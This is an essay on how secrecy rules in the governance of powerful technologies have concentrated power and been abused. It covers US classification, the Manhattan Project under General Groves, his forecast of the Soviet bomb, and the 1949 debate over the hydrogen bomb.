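# Secrecy in the governance of powerful technologies: how control of information has been abused and how secrecy can be limited

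## What secrecy rules are and what they are meant to do

A secrecy rule restricts who may know a fact and sets a penalty for passing it on. Governments have applied such rules to atomic bombs, biological weapons and codes, and AI companies now apply their own rules to the models they build. The usual justification is safety, since an enemy or criminal who lacks the information may be unable to do harm. But the rules also keep information from legislators, scientists and citizens who might object to what insiders are doing. Drawing on the early atomic years, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warned in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that policymakers should weigh any expansion of secrecy carefully and counterbalance it within institutions.

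### Classification, clearance and their private counterparts

Governments classify information by formally marking it as secret and setting penalties for disclosing it. In the United States, classification rests largely on presidential orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* traces these orders to one that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. President Obama's order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), opens by stating that Americans should know what their government does, but that national defense has always required some information to be kept secret.

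The order's test for classification is loose. An authorized official may classify information on deciding that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, provided the official is able to identify or describe the damage. Aftergood (2013), in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy*, pointed out that this rules out little. "National security" means national defense or foreign relations, "damage" means harm, and the official must be *able* to describe the harm but never has to do so. (Steven Aftergood directed the Project on Government Secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists and has sued the Central Intelligence Agency for records, so he has a stake in the dispute.) President Nixon's 1972 order was more concrete because it gave examples of damage that would justify a Top Secret marking, such as armed hostilities against the United States, which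 very few documents could cause. Later orders dropped the examples.

Vague tests produce uneven results. Aftergood found a 2004 Senate report on Iraq in which the censor blacked out the $17.50 price that Iraqi agents would pay for an aluminum tube, but left it in nine pages later. In fiscal year 2011 officials made about 127,000 original classification decisions and more than 92 million derivative ones, which copy already classified information into a new record. Some of this is overclassification, meaning that officials classify information whose release would do no real harm. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *When secrecy gets out of hand* (2011) reports that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, announced that it had declassified an 1809 study of cryptography that Google Books had put online years before.

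A clearance is official permission to see classified information. Galison, in *Removing Knowledge*, counted about four million Americans who held one. To see a particular file, the holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. Compartmentalization applies this principle to the way work is organized. Managers divide secret work so that each person knows only what their own task requires, and a spy in one compartment can betray only part of the whole. But this also keeps colleagues from correcting one another's mistakes. In a passage that Aftergood quotes, the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 complained of excessive compartmentalization among the intelligence agencies, whose staff risked punishment for sharing information and gained little by it.

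An agency that grants a clearance can also withdraw it, and someone who loses a clearance loses their part in the work. The relevant US statute, which ProPublica reproduces, calls for agencies to give reasons and hear a reply, but it leaves in place agency heads' separate powers to cut off access.

Declassification is the formal release of information from classification. Obama's order, published by the White House in January 2010, makes it automatic after 25 years for records of permanent historical value, with some exceptions. Even so, information often stays secret after the reasons for secrecy have passed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, author of a history of American nuclear secrecy, told D'Agostino (2021) that reviewers have gone through only a small fraction of the classified records, so many stay secret because nobody has read them.

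Nuclear information has its own secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data, which covers knowledge about atomic weapons regardless of who produced it, a principle later called "born secret" (Shapin, 2021, *Loose Talk*). Ordinary classification applies only to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the 2009 order.

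A company that wants to hide its own research therefore needs other tools. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law punishes theft of a trade secret but lets a competitor who works it out independently use it. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which an employee, supplier or visitor promises to keep quiet, and the usual sanction for breaking it is a lawsuit. Shapin notes that companies keep secrets to protect profits, while states officially keep them to protect the nation. Company files are also not subject to a 25-year rule or to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anybody request records from a federal agency.

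### What secrecy can protect

Some secrets are easy to defend. Aftergood, a longtime critic of the secrecy system, accepts that secrecy adds to security when it protects the names of intelligence sources, military operations in progress or the design details of advanced weapons. Shapin adds that negotiators can't bargain well once the other side knows their real sticking point. Secrecy can even help efforts to make peace. Zaidi and Dafoe, who are otherwise wary of secrecy, cite Nixon's opening to China and the Oslo Accords as approaches that a nationalistic public might have punished if it had known about them early.

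Technical recipes are harder to keep secret, because others can work them out independently. Harris (2021) observes in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's book, that nuclear knowledge comes from physics that anyone with the right training can learn. So secrecy mostly slows others down. Wellerstein says the best argument for it is that a missing fact may make a country's weapons program more expensive or slower, and that diplomats can use the delay. He thinks this argument is reasonable but hard to prove.

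He also thinks that most officials overrate written secrets. When states have tried and failed to build nuclear weapons, the causes were usually money, politics, treaties or sabotage, and seldom a document they could not get. Somebody who reads how to convert one form of plutonium into another still needs a chemist's skill and an enormous plant. But the code of a computer virus is itself the finished weapon, so anyone who copies it has the weapon. How much protection secrecy gives therefore depends heavily on how much work it takes to turn the information into a weapon. Criminals generally have fewer chemists than states and no large plants, so a missing recipe may stop them entirely where it would only slow a state.

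When an official considers releasing one small fact, the benefit might be a slight improvement in solid-state physics, while the worst case is help for a terrorist. The release can't be undone, so waiting looks sensible. Wellerstein grants that this "isn't bad logic" for any single fact. But when officials apply it to millions of facts, they create a mass of mostly unimportant secrets and a field of policy that outsiders feel unqualified to discuss.

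### Why secrecy gives power to its keepers

The classic statement of the political problem is by the American political scientist Robert Dahl. His essay *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953) appeared in a collection he edited, just as thermonuclear weapons were arriving. Arms Control Wonk's *Human Values in the Atomic Age* (2013) places the collection in a season of scapegoating in Washington. "Elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy," Dahl wrote (quoted by Shapin). He reasoned that people need information to influence a policy, so those with influence can hardly outnumber those with the information. Restricting information therefore reduces the number of people who can influence policy, even if no one has bad intentions.

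Secrecy can leave decisions to a small elite even when four million people hold clearances, because need-to-know rules keep nearly all of them out of any given decision. Elected representatives can receive secrets on voters' behalf, just as voters delegate other decisions to better-informed people, but this works only if the representatives can check what they are told. In *Secrecy and Accountability in U.S. Intelligence* (Aftergood, 1996), a Senate staff member explains that about a dozen full-time budget staff in Congress oversaw intelligence programs worth billions of dollars and depended on the agencies for their facts. Even this limited oversight had some effect. The paper also quotes Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who thought that some "awfully crazy schemes" might have won approval if officials had not expected hard questions from Congress.

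Dahl's argument concerns who takes part in decisions. Secrecy also affects who wins the argument, both among those deciding and in public, because people cannot rebut facts they are not allowed to see. *Security Classification of Information*, a general treatise, warns that officials can too easily claim inside knowledge of a matter that citizens want to influence.

A dispute over the US intelligence budget, which Aftergood recounts in his 2013 article, shows how this works even in open court. In 1976 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, concluded that publishing the annual total would do no damage. The CIA's director released the total in 1997 and again in 1998. The next year the agency refused, and its director, George Tenet, swore that disclosure could damage national security because changes in the budget would reveal how the government rated its own spies. A federal court accepted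 this, although the two earlier totals were already public, and the government did not authorize another release until 2007. Tenet may have been right, but Aftergood, the plaintiff, had no access to the evidence that would have settled the question.

Officials can also use secrecy to hide mistakes. Scott Horton, writing in The Intercept (2015), argues that bureaucrats who keep legitimate secrets use the same powers to cover up incompetence, failed policies and sometimes crimes. As Harris notes, Nixon's 1972 order expressly forbade using secrecy to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment. But an outsider who can't see a document can't tell whether an official has broken that rule. Insiders may not look closely either. *Secret Innovation*, a theoretical study of secret research, concludes that managers may fail to monitor their researchers even when monitoring is free and perfect. Uncorrected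 errors also hurt the state itself. Hathaway (2021) lists bad decisions among the ways secrecy harms national security.

People who keep secrets also choose what to disclose. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Wellerstein as saying that "disclosure could be a form of control as well". He told D'Agostino that most leaks to journalists come from officials who want to end a program or hurt a rival, and that these leaks reveal only part of an internal debate. Such a leak can inform the public but also mislead it, because it leaves out the rest of the debate.

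### Three kinds of secrecy, and four things to keep secret

In a 1996 paper, Aftergood sorts official secrets into three kinds. Genuine national security secrecy covers information that could do identifiable damage if disclosed, such as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Political secrecy is the deliberate abuse of classification for political advantage, whatever the security risk. He thought it was the rarest and most dangerous kind. His extreme example is MKULTRA, a CIA program of behavior-modification experiments on people who did not know they were subjects. Bureaucratic secrecy comes from organizations' habit, described by the sociologist Max Weber, of limiting what outsiders learn in order to control how they are seen. Aftergood believed this habit accounted for most classified pages. The CIA, for example, refused to release budget figures going back to 1947, though other agencies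 had already declassified many of them.

Gibbs (1995), in *Secrecy and International Relations*, gave three similar explanations, which he called external threat, bureaucratic politics and internal threat. This agreement lends the categories some support, but sorting secrets by motive is difficult because outsiders rarely see motives. Aftergood classed the secrecy of the current intelligence budget as political abuse, while Tenet swore that it was genuine. Tenet may have believed this, since people who handle secrets all day can come to see danger in most disclosures. Aftergood concedes that the boundaries between the categories are unclear and that a secret can move from one to another as it ages.

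It also helps to look at *what* is secret, which is easier to observe. The protective argument is strongest for technical recipes, which tell the reader how to make or do something. Hiding the existence of a program may be necessary for a while, such as before a raid, but it removes nearly every outside check, because people who have never heard of a program can't demand its papers, sue for them or ask their representatives about it.

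Secrecy can also cover a third kind of information, the harm a program does. The people harmed usually have the most need to know about it, and a foreign enemy tends to gain little from a list of victims. But some information about harm is useful to an enemy. For example, data on a plutonium plant's discharges can reveal how much plutonium it makes.

The last category is the rules officials use to govern the technology, including the rules about secrecy itself. Wellerstein once requested a classification guide, the document that tells reviewers what to withhold, and received two copies that different censors had redacted differently, so he could sometimes recover the full text by combining them. Most of the redacted material was mundane, like the size of a nozzle. A government has some reason to keep such a guide secret, since an adversary could learn from it which facts matter, but nobody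 else can hold officials to rules that only the officials have read.

These four are often classified together in one file, so a good reason to hide the recipe also serves to hide the rest. But they can be separated. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when the US Department of Energy opened many of its nuclear files in the 1990s, environmentalists wanted environmental data, arms controllers wanted stockpile figures, and nobody was interested in a good deal of the technical detail. Aftergood's *Secrecy in U.S. National Security* makes the same point about a diplomatic message, a submarine's navigation system and a pending hostage rescue, which differ in the damage a leak could do and in how long they stay sensitive.

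Anyone judging a particular case of secrecy can start with six questions:

- What was hidden: a recipe, the existence of a program, its harms, or the rules that governed it?
- From whom? The official answer is usually a foreign enemy, and it is sometimes wrong. Soviet spies told Moscow that American codebreakers were reading its intelligence messages, Shapin relates, while President Truman did not know of the work.
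- Who decided, and did that person stand to gain?
- What did the secrecy protect, and for how long?
- What did it allow that openness would have prevented?
- How did the facts come out? An orderly declassification suggests that the system can correct itself. A leak, a lawsuit or an accident suggests that, without it, the secret would have lasted longer.

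## General Groves and the atomic secret, 1942–1947

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States, with help from Britain and Canada. In September 1942 the Army gave command of the project to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. He kept it until January 1947, when, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin describes Groves as the only person with access to every side of the work, from the physics to the supply of ore. That access made him useful in many decisions and hard to contradict. Much of Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence for their warning about secrecy comes from his career. Most of it holds up, though some is weaker than they suggest.

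### From building plants to advising a president

Groves was first responsible for the plants that would make the bomb's fuel. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he then took on scientific research, weapon design, security, intelligence and counterintelligence, and finally a part in planning the bombing missions and in postwar policy.

Compartmentalization helps explain this growth. An engineer separating uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, normally did not know what the bomb designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, were doing, so hardly anyone below Groves could answer a question that involved both sites. He also told everyone on the project to telephone him, without going through their superiors, if they thought something would delay the bomb by even a day. When the Army wanted someone to investigate foreign atomic programs, Groves was the easy choice, because any other officer would first have had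 to learn the secret.

Groves gained control of targeting in much the same way. In early spring 1945 he set up the Target Committee, which, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, included scientists who calculated how much damage the bomb would do. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, lists the committee's preferred targets in late May as Kokura Arsenal, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto. But Secretary of War Henry Stimson, a civilian who knew the facts, could still overrule Groves. He struck Kyoto, the old imperial capital, off the list and kept it off, although Groves continued to argue for it.

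Even Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became president after Franklin Roosevelt's death in April 1945. Stimson and Groves briefed him on April 25, using a paper Groves had written two days earlier. The *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* explained the project and argued that the country would be much safer, and peace more likely, if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons. Truman therefore got both a policy recommendation and the facts he needed to judge it from the same man.

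Groves had a say in postwar plans too. He attended the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb and on later controls, by invitation rather than as a member. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) list him as a guest at the July 19 meeting, which opened with the future research program. Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, the War Department lawyers who drafted the Army's bill for controlling atomic energy, were also guests, though Royall came only for a later item. In early 1946 the State Department wanted independent consultants, under David Lilienthal, to study international control. Groves proposed his own technical advisers instead and, by Zaidi and Dafoe's account, almost ended the consultants' work before it began.

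### What Congress could ask

Congress paid for the project, but only a few congressional leaders had been told what it was. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, started asking about the huge new plants. Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. Groves later told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that the project cost about $2 billion and directly employed 120,000 people at its peak.

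He gave those figures in November 1945, when the bomb was no longer secret and senators could question him about it. Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked how long Groves would need to build a bomb again if he started with only knowledge and experience. Groves answered that it would probably take two years if he had complete authority and no interference "by suggestions from lots of people", but might take five to ten with interference. He recommended that a new commission run atomic energy with broad discretionary powers, subject only to Congress and the president.

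On several technical points, Groves said he would rather answer in a closed session. Some senators were content to leave the choice to him. Bourke Hickenlooper said he had great faith in the general's discretion and felt free to ask anything, since Groves would not answer if the answer could do harm. This was a reasonable way to protect a secret, but it let the witness decide what the committee could examine in public. It mattered most when the subject was how long the American atomic monopoly would last.

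### The twenty-year estimate

The shorter the American atomic monopoly, the more an early agreement with Moscow was worth, because the United States would have less time to keep building bombs and wait for Moscow to accept its terms. American forecasts of how long the monopoly would last varied enormously, as the examples below show. Most come from Gordin's article. Where a forecaster gave no year, the year in the last column is calculated from the forecast.

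| Forecaster | When | Estimate for a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 1960–1965 |
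| Senator Vandenberg | December 1945 | perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–1953 |
| Actual Soviet test | | | August 1949 |

Groves's three answers addressed somewhat different questions, though he may also have inflated his number as his audience grew. His estimate of 15 to 20 years assumed that the other country worked in complete secrecy. He told the senators that a country working openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, would need five to seven years. Neither estimate covered a country that worked in secret and stole information from others.

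The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Groves until he admitted that the estimate was a guess, though Groves added that he had a better basis for guessing than anyone else. When McMahon pointed out that the project's scientists disagreed, Groves replied that some did, depending on how well they knew the industrial problems as opposed to the pure science. His argument had some merit. The Hanford plant in Washington state, which made plutonium, had needed more than 10,000 subcontractors, and Groves thought that at least half of their products required special know-how. But Groves had divided the project into compartments, so scientists in one could hardly learn about the industrial problems in another.

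Senator Thomas Hart then noticed that Groves had not mentioned raw materials. Groves would not discuss them in an open hearing, and he warned the reporters behind him not to draw any conclusions from his silence.

In fact, there was a good deal to read into it. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) explains that Groves chaired the Trust and used it to try to control the world market in uranium ore. Four days after the hearing, in a secret letter to Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson (Groves to Patterson, 1945), he put the Trust's share at 97 percent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. Gordin turns this into 97 percent of the world's *known* uranium, a much stronger claim. Groves also listed ore that nobody was mining yet. Large deposits of low-grade ore might come into use in ten years or more if cost were ignored, and the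 Trust's countries held only 35 percent of those, with the rest in Russia and Argentina.

He thought that Russia's ore would very probably stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". This assumption was the estimate's main weakness, because Stalin was willing to disregard costs. The Soviet state sent prospectors across Central Asia and stripped factories from Eastern Europe, while its impoverished citizens went without. It also used German uranium, which forecasters had underrated, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a summary of Gordin's book on the subject.

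An outside expert who saw the report might have asked what would happen if Stalin ignored the expense, but hardly anyone had the chance, because Groves wanted the information kept even from American citizens "who might be tempted to profit" by it. Szilard had already run into this problem. In May 1945 he went to the White House to warn Truman about an arms race, and Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state (Stanford University has a timeline of these weeks). By Szilard's later account, Byrnes replied that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia.

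Zaidi and Dafoe write that secrecy rules stifled Szilard and two others who expected a shorter monopoly, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. "Stifled" fits Szilard better than Bush and Conant, who directed much of American wartime science. In September 1944 they told Stimson that a capable country could reach the American position of that time in three or four years, an estimate that proved very close. But they could not make the case to Congress or the press while the bomb itself was secret.

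Groves persuaded the president and much of the public that the American monopoly would last a long time, but not everyone in the government accepted his estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly, in early 1946, directly to Groves. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. But by October 1946 the government's central intelligence analysts were predicting a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. They had very little evidence, but they came closer to the truth than Groves did. The CIA's account of the episode says that their forecast barely changed until the Soviet test.

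Gordin finds the same pattern more widely, with people who had more access to secrets tending to predict that a Soviet bomb would take longer. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Insiders knew how hard the work had been, and Groves also knew about the uranium. But they knew very little about the Soviet Union, where the United States had no agents. Papers published in 1939 and 1940, available in any good library, held one useful clue. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a study by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, later concluded from these papers that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any country's.

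Groves grew more confident over time. In June 1948 he told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them complete blueprints at the end of the war (War on the Rocks). The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, three years and nine months after his Senate testimony, in which his minimum estimate had been a breathing space of five to seven years "in any case".

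The error probably affected diplomacy. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he and his associates preferred no deal to a softer one, because they expected America to stay dominant for decades without a deal. Four years of dominance would have been a much weaker reason to hold out. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed anyway because the American and Soviet governments trusted each other so little, so it would be wrong to blame the estimate for the arms race.

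### War plans without a bomb count

Secrecy also kept information from the armed forces. Between 1945 and 1947 staff officers wrote plans for atomic war without knowing how many bombs existed or how they would be allowed to use them. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and calculated that the air force would need 98 bombs, plus 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven bombs. None of the bases in the plan had the pits needed to load atomic bombs into aircraft, or anywhere to store the bombs.

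These details come from Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely on later military histories. The planners listed the 196 bombs as a requirement, so they may not have believed that so many existed. But a requirement 28 times the actual stockpile was little use to a commander who might have to fight that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, officially complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them too.

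The United States had good reason to hide the size of its atomic stockpile from Moscow, since seven bombs would have frightened Stalin less than a hundred. The reason for hiding it from the officers planning for war is less clear. In April 1947 Lilienthal, by then head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman how little of the stockpile was ready. The commission's written report left the figures blank, and he gave them aloud.

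The public knew even less about what an atomic war would be like. Zaidi and Dafoe give the example of a hearing in the fall of 1945 at which Groves shocked the audience by remarking that such a war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. If they mean the November hearing, the story is a little unfair to him. In the transcript, McMahon proposes the figure, for bombs planted around 40 American cities, and Groves accepts it and says that everyone else would still win the war. He also told the senators that radiation had caused relatively few of the casualties in Japan. The Joint Chiefs were more calculating, and warned in a later report that impressing the horrors of such wars on Americans, while the populations of police states remained unaware of them, could endanger American security.

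### Scientists who objected

The scientists who most wanted to debate the use of the bomb could do so only among themselves. In June 1945, seven of them at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to prevent one. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

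Franck carried the report to Washington, where officials told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an aide. It isn't clear that Stimson ever read it. Four senior scientists who advised the Interim Committee then reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On June 21 the committee confirmed its earlier advice to use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. Insiders briefly considered a demonstration, but Congress, the public and most of the project's workers never heard the argument before the bombs fell.

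Szilard tried again with a petition to Truman, dated July 17, 1945, the day after the first test explosion. Seventy scientists, including Szilard, signed it. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Because the subject was secret, they could not just mail it to him. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy on July 24, and Groves's office sent it to Stimson's on August 1. Historians have found no sign that Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

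Groves had the petition for about a week. Faster delivery probably would not have changed anything, because the order to bomb, which Groves had drafted, went out on July 25. His part in the petition's classification after the war is easier to criticize. The Army classified it as secret, so Szilard could not publish it, even though the world already knew about the bomb and the petition contained a moral argument and no technical instructions.

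Groves and Szilard had been enemies for years. In 1942 Groves drafted an order to intern Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, as an enemy alien, but Stimson would not sign it. Army agents later followed Szilard. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalls friendly lunches in Chicago that were meant to build goodwill. His officer there reported that the physicist Eugene Wigner would go back to the university much happier, but that Szilard would then drop into his room and undo the goodwill within minutes. Groves evidently blamed Szilard for stirring up discontent that others might have seen as a grievance the scientists shared.

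Zaidi and Dafoe list Szilard, Lilienthal, J. Robert Oppenheimer and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr as people whom Groves discredited by calling them careless with secrets, or even traitors. Their claim about Groves is strongest for Szilard. Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, and the two leaders themselves then agreed to have his activities investigated. In 1943 Groves had insisted on clearing Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, over the objections of security officers.

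The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos in 1943 after objecting to the security rules. The minutes of the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised Groves, mention only the "alleged reasons" for his resignation. Two and a half years later he was the Senate committee's scientific adviser, and he was present when Groves declined to discuss uranium.

### The spy stories of February 1946

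In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a Soviet spy ring. Governments kept his story quiet for five months, until American journalists reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States.

The spy stories came at a good time for the Army, because Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy at home. The May-Johnson bill, which Royall and Marbury had drafted, would have given the military a strong role, but McMahon wanted civilians in charge. Zaidi and Dafoe say the spy stories increased support for the bill and that Truman, following public opinion, declined to back civilian control. Rumors also spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge, and some scientists spoke less about sharing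 control with other countries.

Groves may have been the journalists' confidential source. He gained from the stories and was in a position to know about the case, but that doesn't prove he was the source. Some historians suspect someone at the Justice Department or the FBI instead, possibly the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover. Whoever it was, an official with access to secrets released part of one during a vote that it could influence, and readers could not judge how serious the spying was. Groves himself later played down the spying's importance.

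McMahon's side won most of what it wanted. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission, though it also gave the military a formal channel to the commission and imposed strict legal control on nuclear information, which McMahon's original bill had left much more open. The scare therefore probably did more to tighten the secrecy rules than to decide who would run the program.

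### What can be said for Groves

When Groves took command, many of his scientists were refugees who feared that Germany was ahead, and nobody in Washington could know that the German program would stall. Secrecy also made the attack on Hiroshima a surprise, which Groves believed had helped to end the war, although he admitted to the senators that he did not know how much. There was a reason for his silence about uranium too, since an announcement would have shown Stalin where he was vulnerable and might have raised the price of ore. Groves offered to say more behind closed doors, which is how legislatures usually deal with such secrets, but people debating the issue in public had only his open testimony to rely on.

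The system failed badly as protection against spies, who passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both at Los Alamos, described methods for separating uranium. David Greenglass, who also worked there, supplied part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. Two spies separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which mattered a great deal because each report confirmed that the other was not an American trick. The Soviets copied the design for their first test. The design also helped them get around their uranium shortage, because their poor ore was good enough for making plutonium but would have made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive to build.

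In Groves's defense, the leak was worst at Los Alamos, where his rules were weakest. Oppenheimer had persuaded him to let scientists there talk fairly freely across divisions, because they could not have solved the design problems otherwise. Stricter compartments might have kept some material from Fuchs and Hall, but they might also have delayed the Army by some months. However, much of what the Soviets learned was public. Days after Hiroshima, the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, partly to define what people could discuss. Groves worried that uncontrolled leaks would "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of the problems they had to solve.

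*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* goes further, claiming that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies. Groves's remark about Congress fits that claim but does not prove it, since other officials had other reasons for releasing the report, including a belief that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb. The paper also estimates that the Soviets would have had a bomb within a few years even without spies. If so, espionage explains only a small part of Groves's mistake.

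Groves's forecast wasn't foolish either. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves named, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, were what slowed the Soviets most. The physicists who guessed five or six years were closer partly by luck. They paid less attention to those obstacles, and Stalin then forced his way through them.

The last point in Groves's favor is that people without access to the secrets were wrong as well. By October 1947 about 60 percent of Americans in one survey believed that Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity. Zaidi and Dafoe call the public and Groves comparably mistaken, in opposite directions, but the public was a few years early, while Groves's estimate to the Senate was 11 to 16 years late. Still, the survey shows that being outside the secret does not by itself make people well informed. The public had Groves's public forecasts, frightening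 stories about spies and almost no figures with which to check either.

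## The hydrogen bomb decision and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949–1954

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Within weeks a small group of officials and scientists was arguing in secret about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to fuse light ones, and its backers hoped for perhaps a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that the country would pursue it. Most Americans had first heard of the question about ten weeks earlier, after a senator accidentally disclosed it.

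### Who knew there was a question

Physicists had worked on the Super since 1942, though seldom with much urgency. Two people had hinted at it in print in 1947, to little effect. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that even Truman seemed unaware of the work before the Soviet test. Need-to-know rules sometimes stopped nuclear physicists from discussing technical problems with colleagues. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which often attacked secrecy, chose not to print speculation about the weapon in case it encouraged the Soviets to start a race.

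The Super's supporters acted first. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort on the scale of the one that had built the atomic bomb. Five days later the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator McMahon, who now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that the Soviets might be ahead. As evidence they cited the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa's expertise in light elements. In fact Kapitsa had fallen out with the head of the Soviet bomb project, and Stalin had removed him from his institute in 1946. The associate director of Los Alamos admitted that month that the Americans had no way to know how the Soviet work was going. But McMahon was soon warning the commission that Moscow might have given the Super top priority.

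Nobody seems to have kept a list of everyone who knew about the hydrogen bomb debate. Truman received formal advice from eight scientific advisers, the five atomic energy commissioners, the Joint Chiefs and two cabinet secretaries, while the 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy applied pressure from Congress. Galison and Bernstein name 25 scientists who argued hard for or against the bomb, including some who spoke publicly only after the leak. So in a country of 150 million, perhaps a few dozen people had a real say in the decision.

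### What the advisers wanted to publish

The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the Super. Eight of them met in Washington over the last weekend of October. According to the diary of Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, Conant asked at the outset whether the government could declassify both the fact that it was considering such a weapon and what the weapon would do. Lilienthal replied that the president could certainly announce it. Privately he expected Truman to tell them to "move along but don't say anything about it".

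The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of working within five years if the country made a concerted effort. But only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once the ignition problem was solved, the bomb's explosive power would be limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry, because designers could keep adding cheap deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. All eight members opposed an all-out effort to build it.

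The committee also recommended declassifying enough for the government to make a public statement about the weapon. The statement would name deuterium as the main source of energy, describe the scale of destruction and explain that the weapon had no known civilian use. It could leave out two technical details: how to ignite the fuel, and the role of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that the designers thought they would need.

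The members split over how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex opposing it unconditionally. They warned that it might become a "weapon of genocide" and argued that America's atomic bombs could deter or answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack just as well. They also thought that by refusing to build it, the United States could set an example that might limit future wars. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting such a program was wrong and to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They argued that if another country broke the pledge, its test would probably be detectable from a distance, and the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

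Both annexes had weaknesses. Galison and Bernstein point out that the members had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and did not explain why they now opposed it. The majority also thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets could build one within a decade, but the Soviets tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb six years later.

The strongest military argument against the Super was that it offered only a modest advantage over the atomic bombs America already had. Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, compared the two in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. For any realistic target, he thought, thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce about eight atomic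 bombs. Allowing for the extra time and effort as well, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources.

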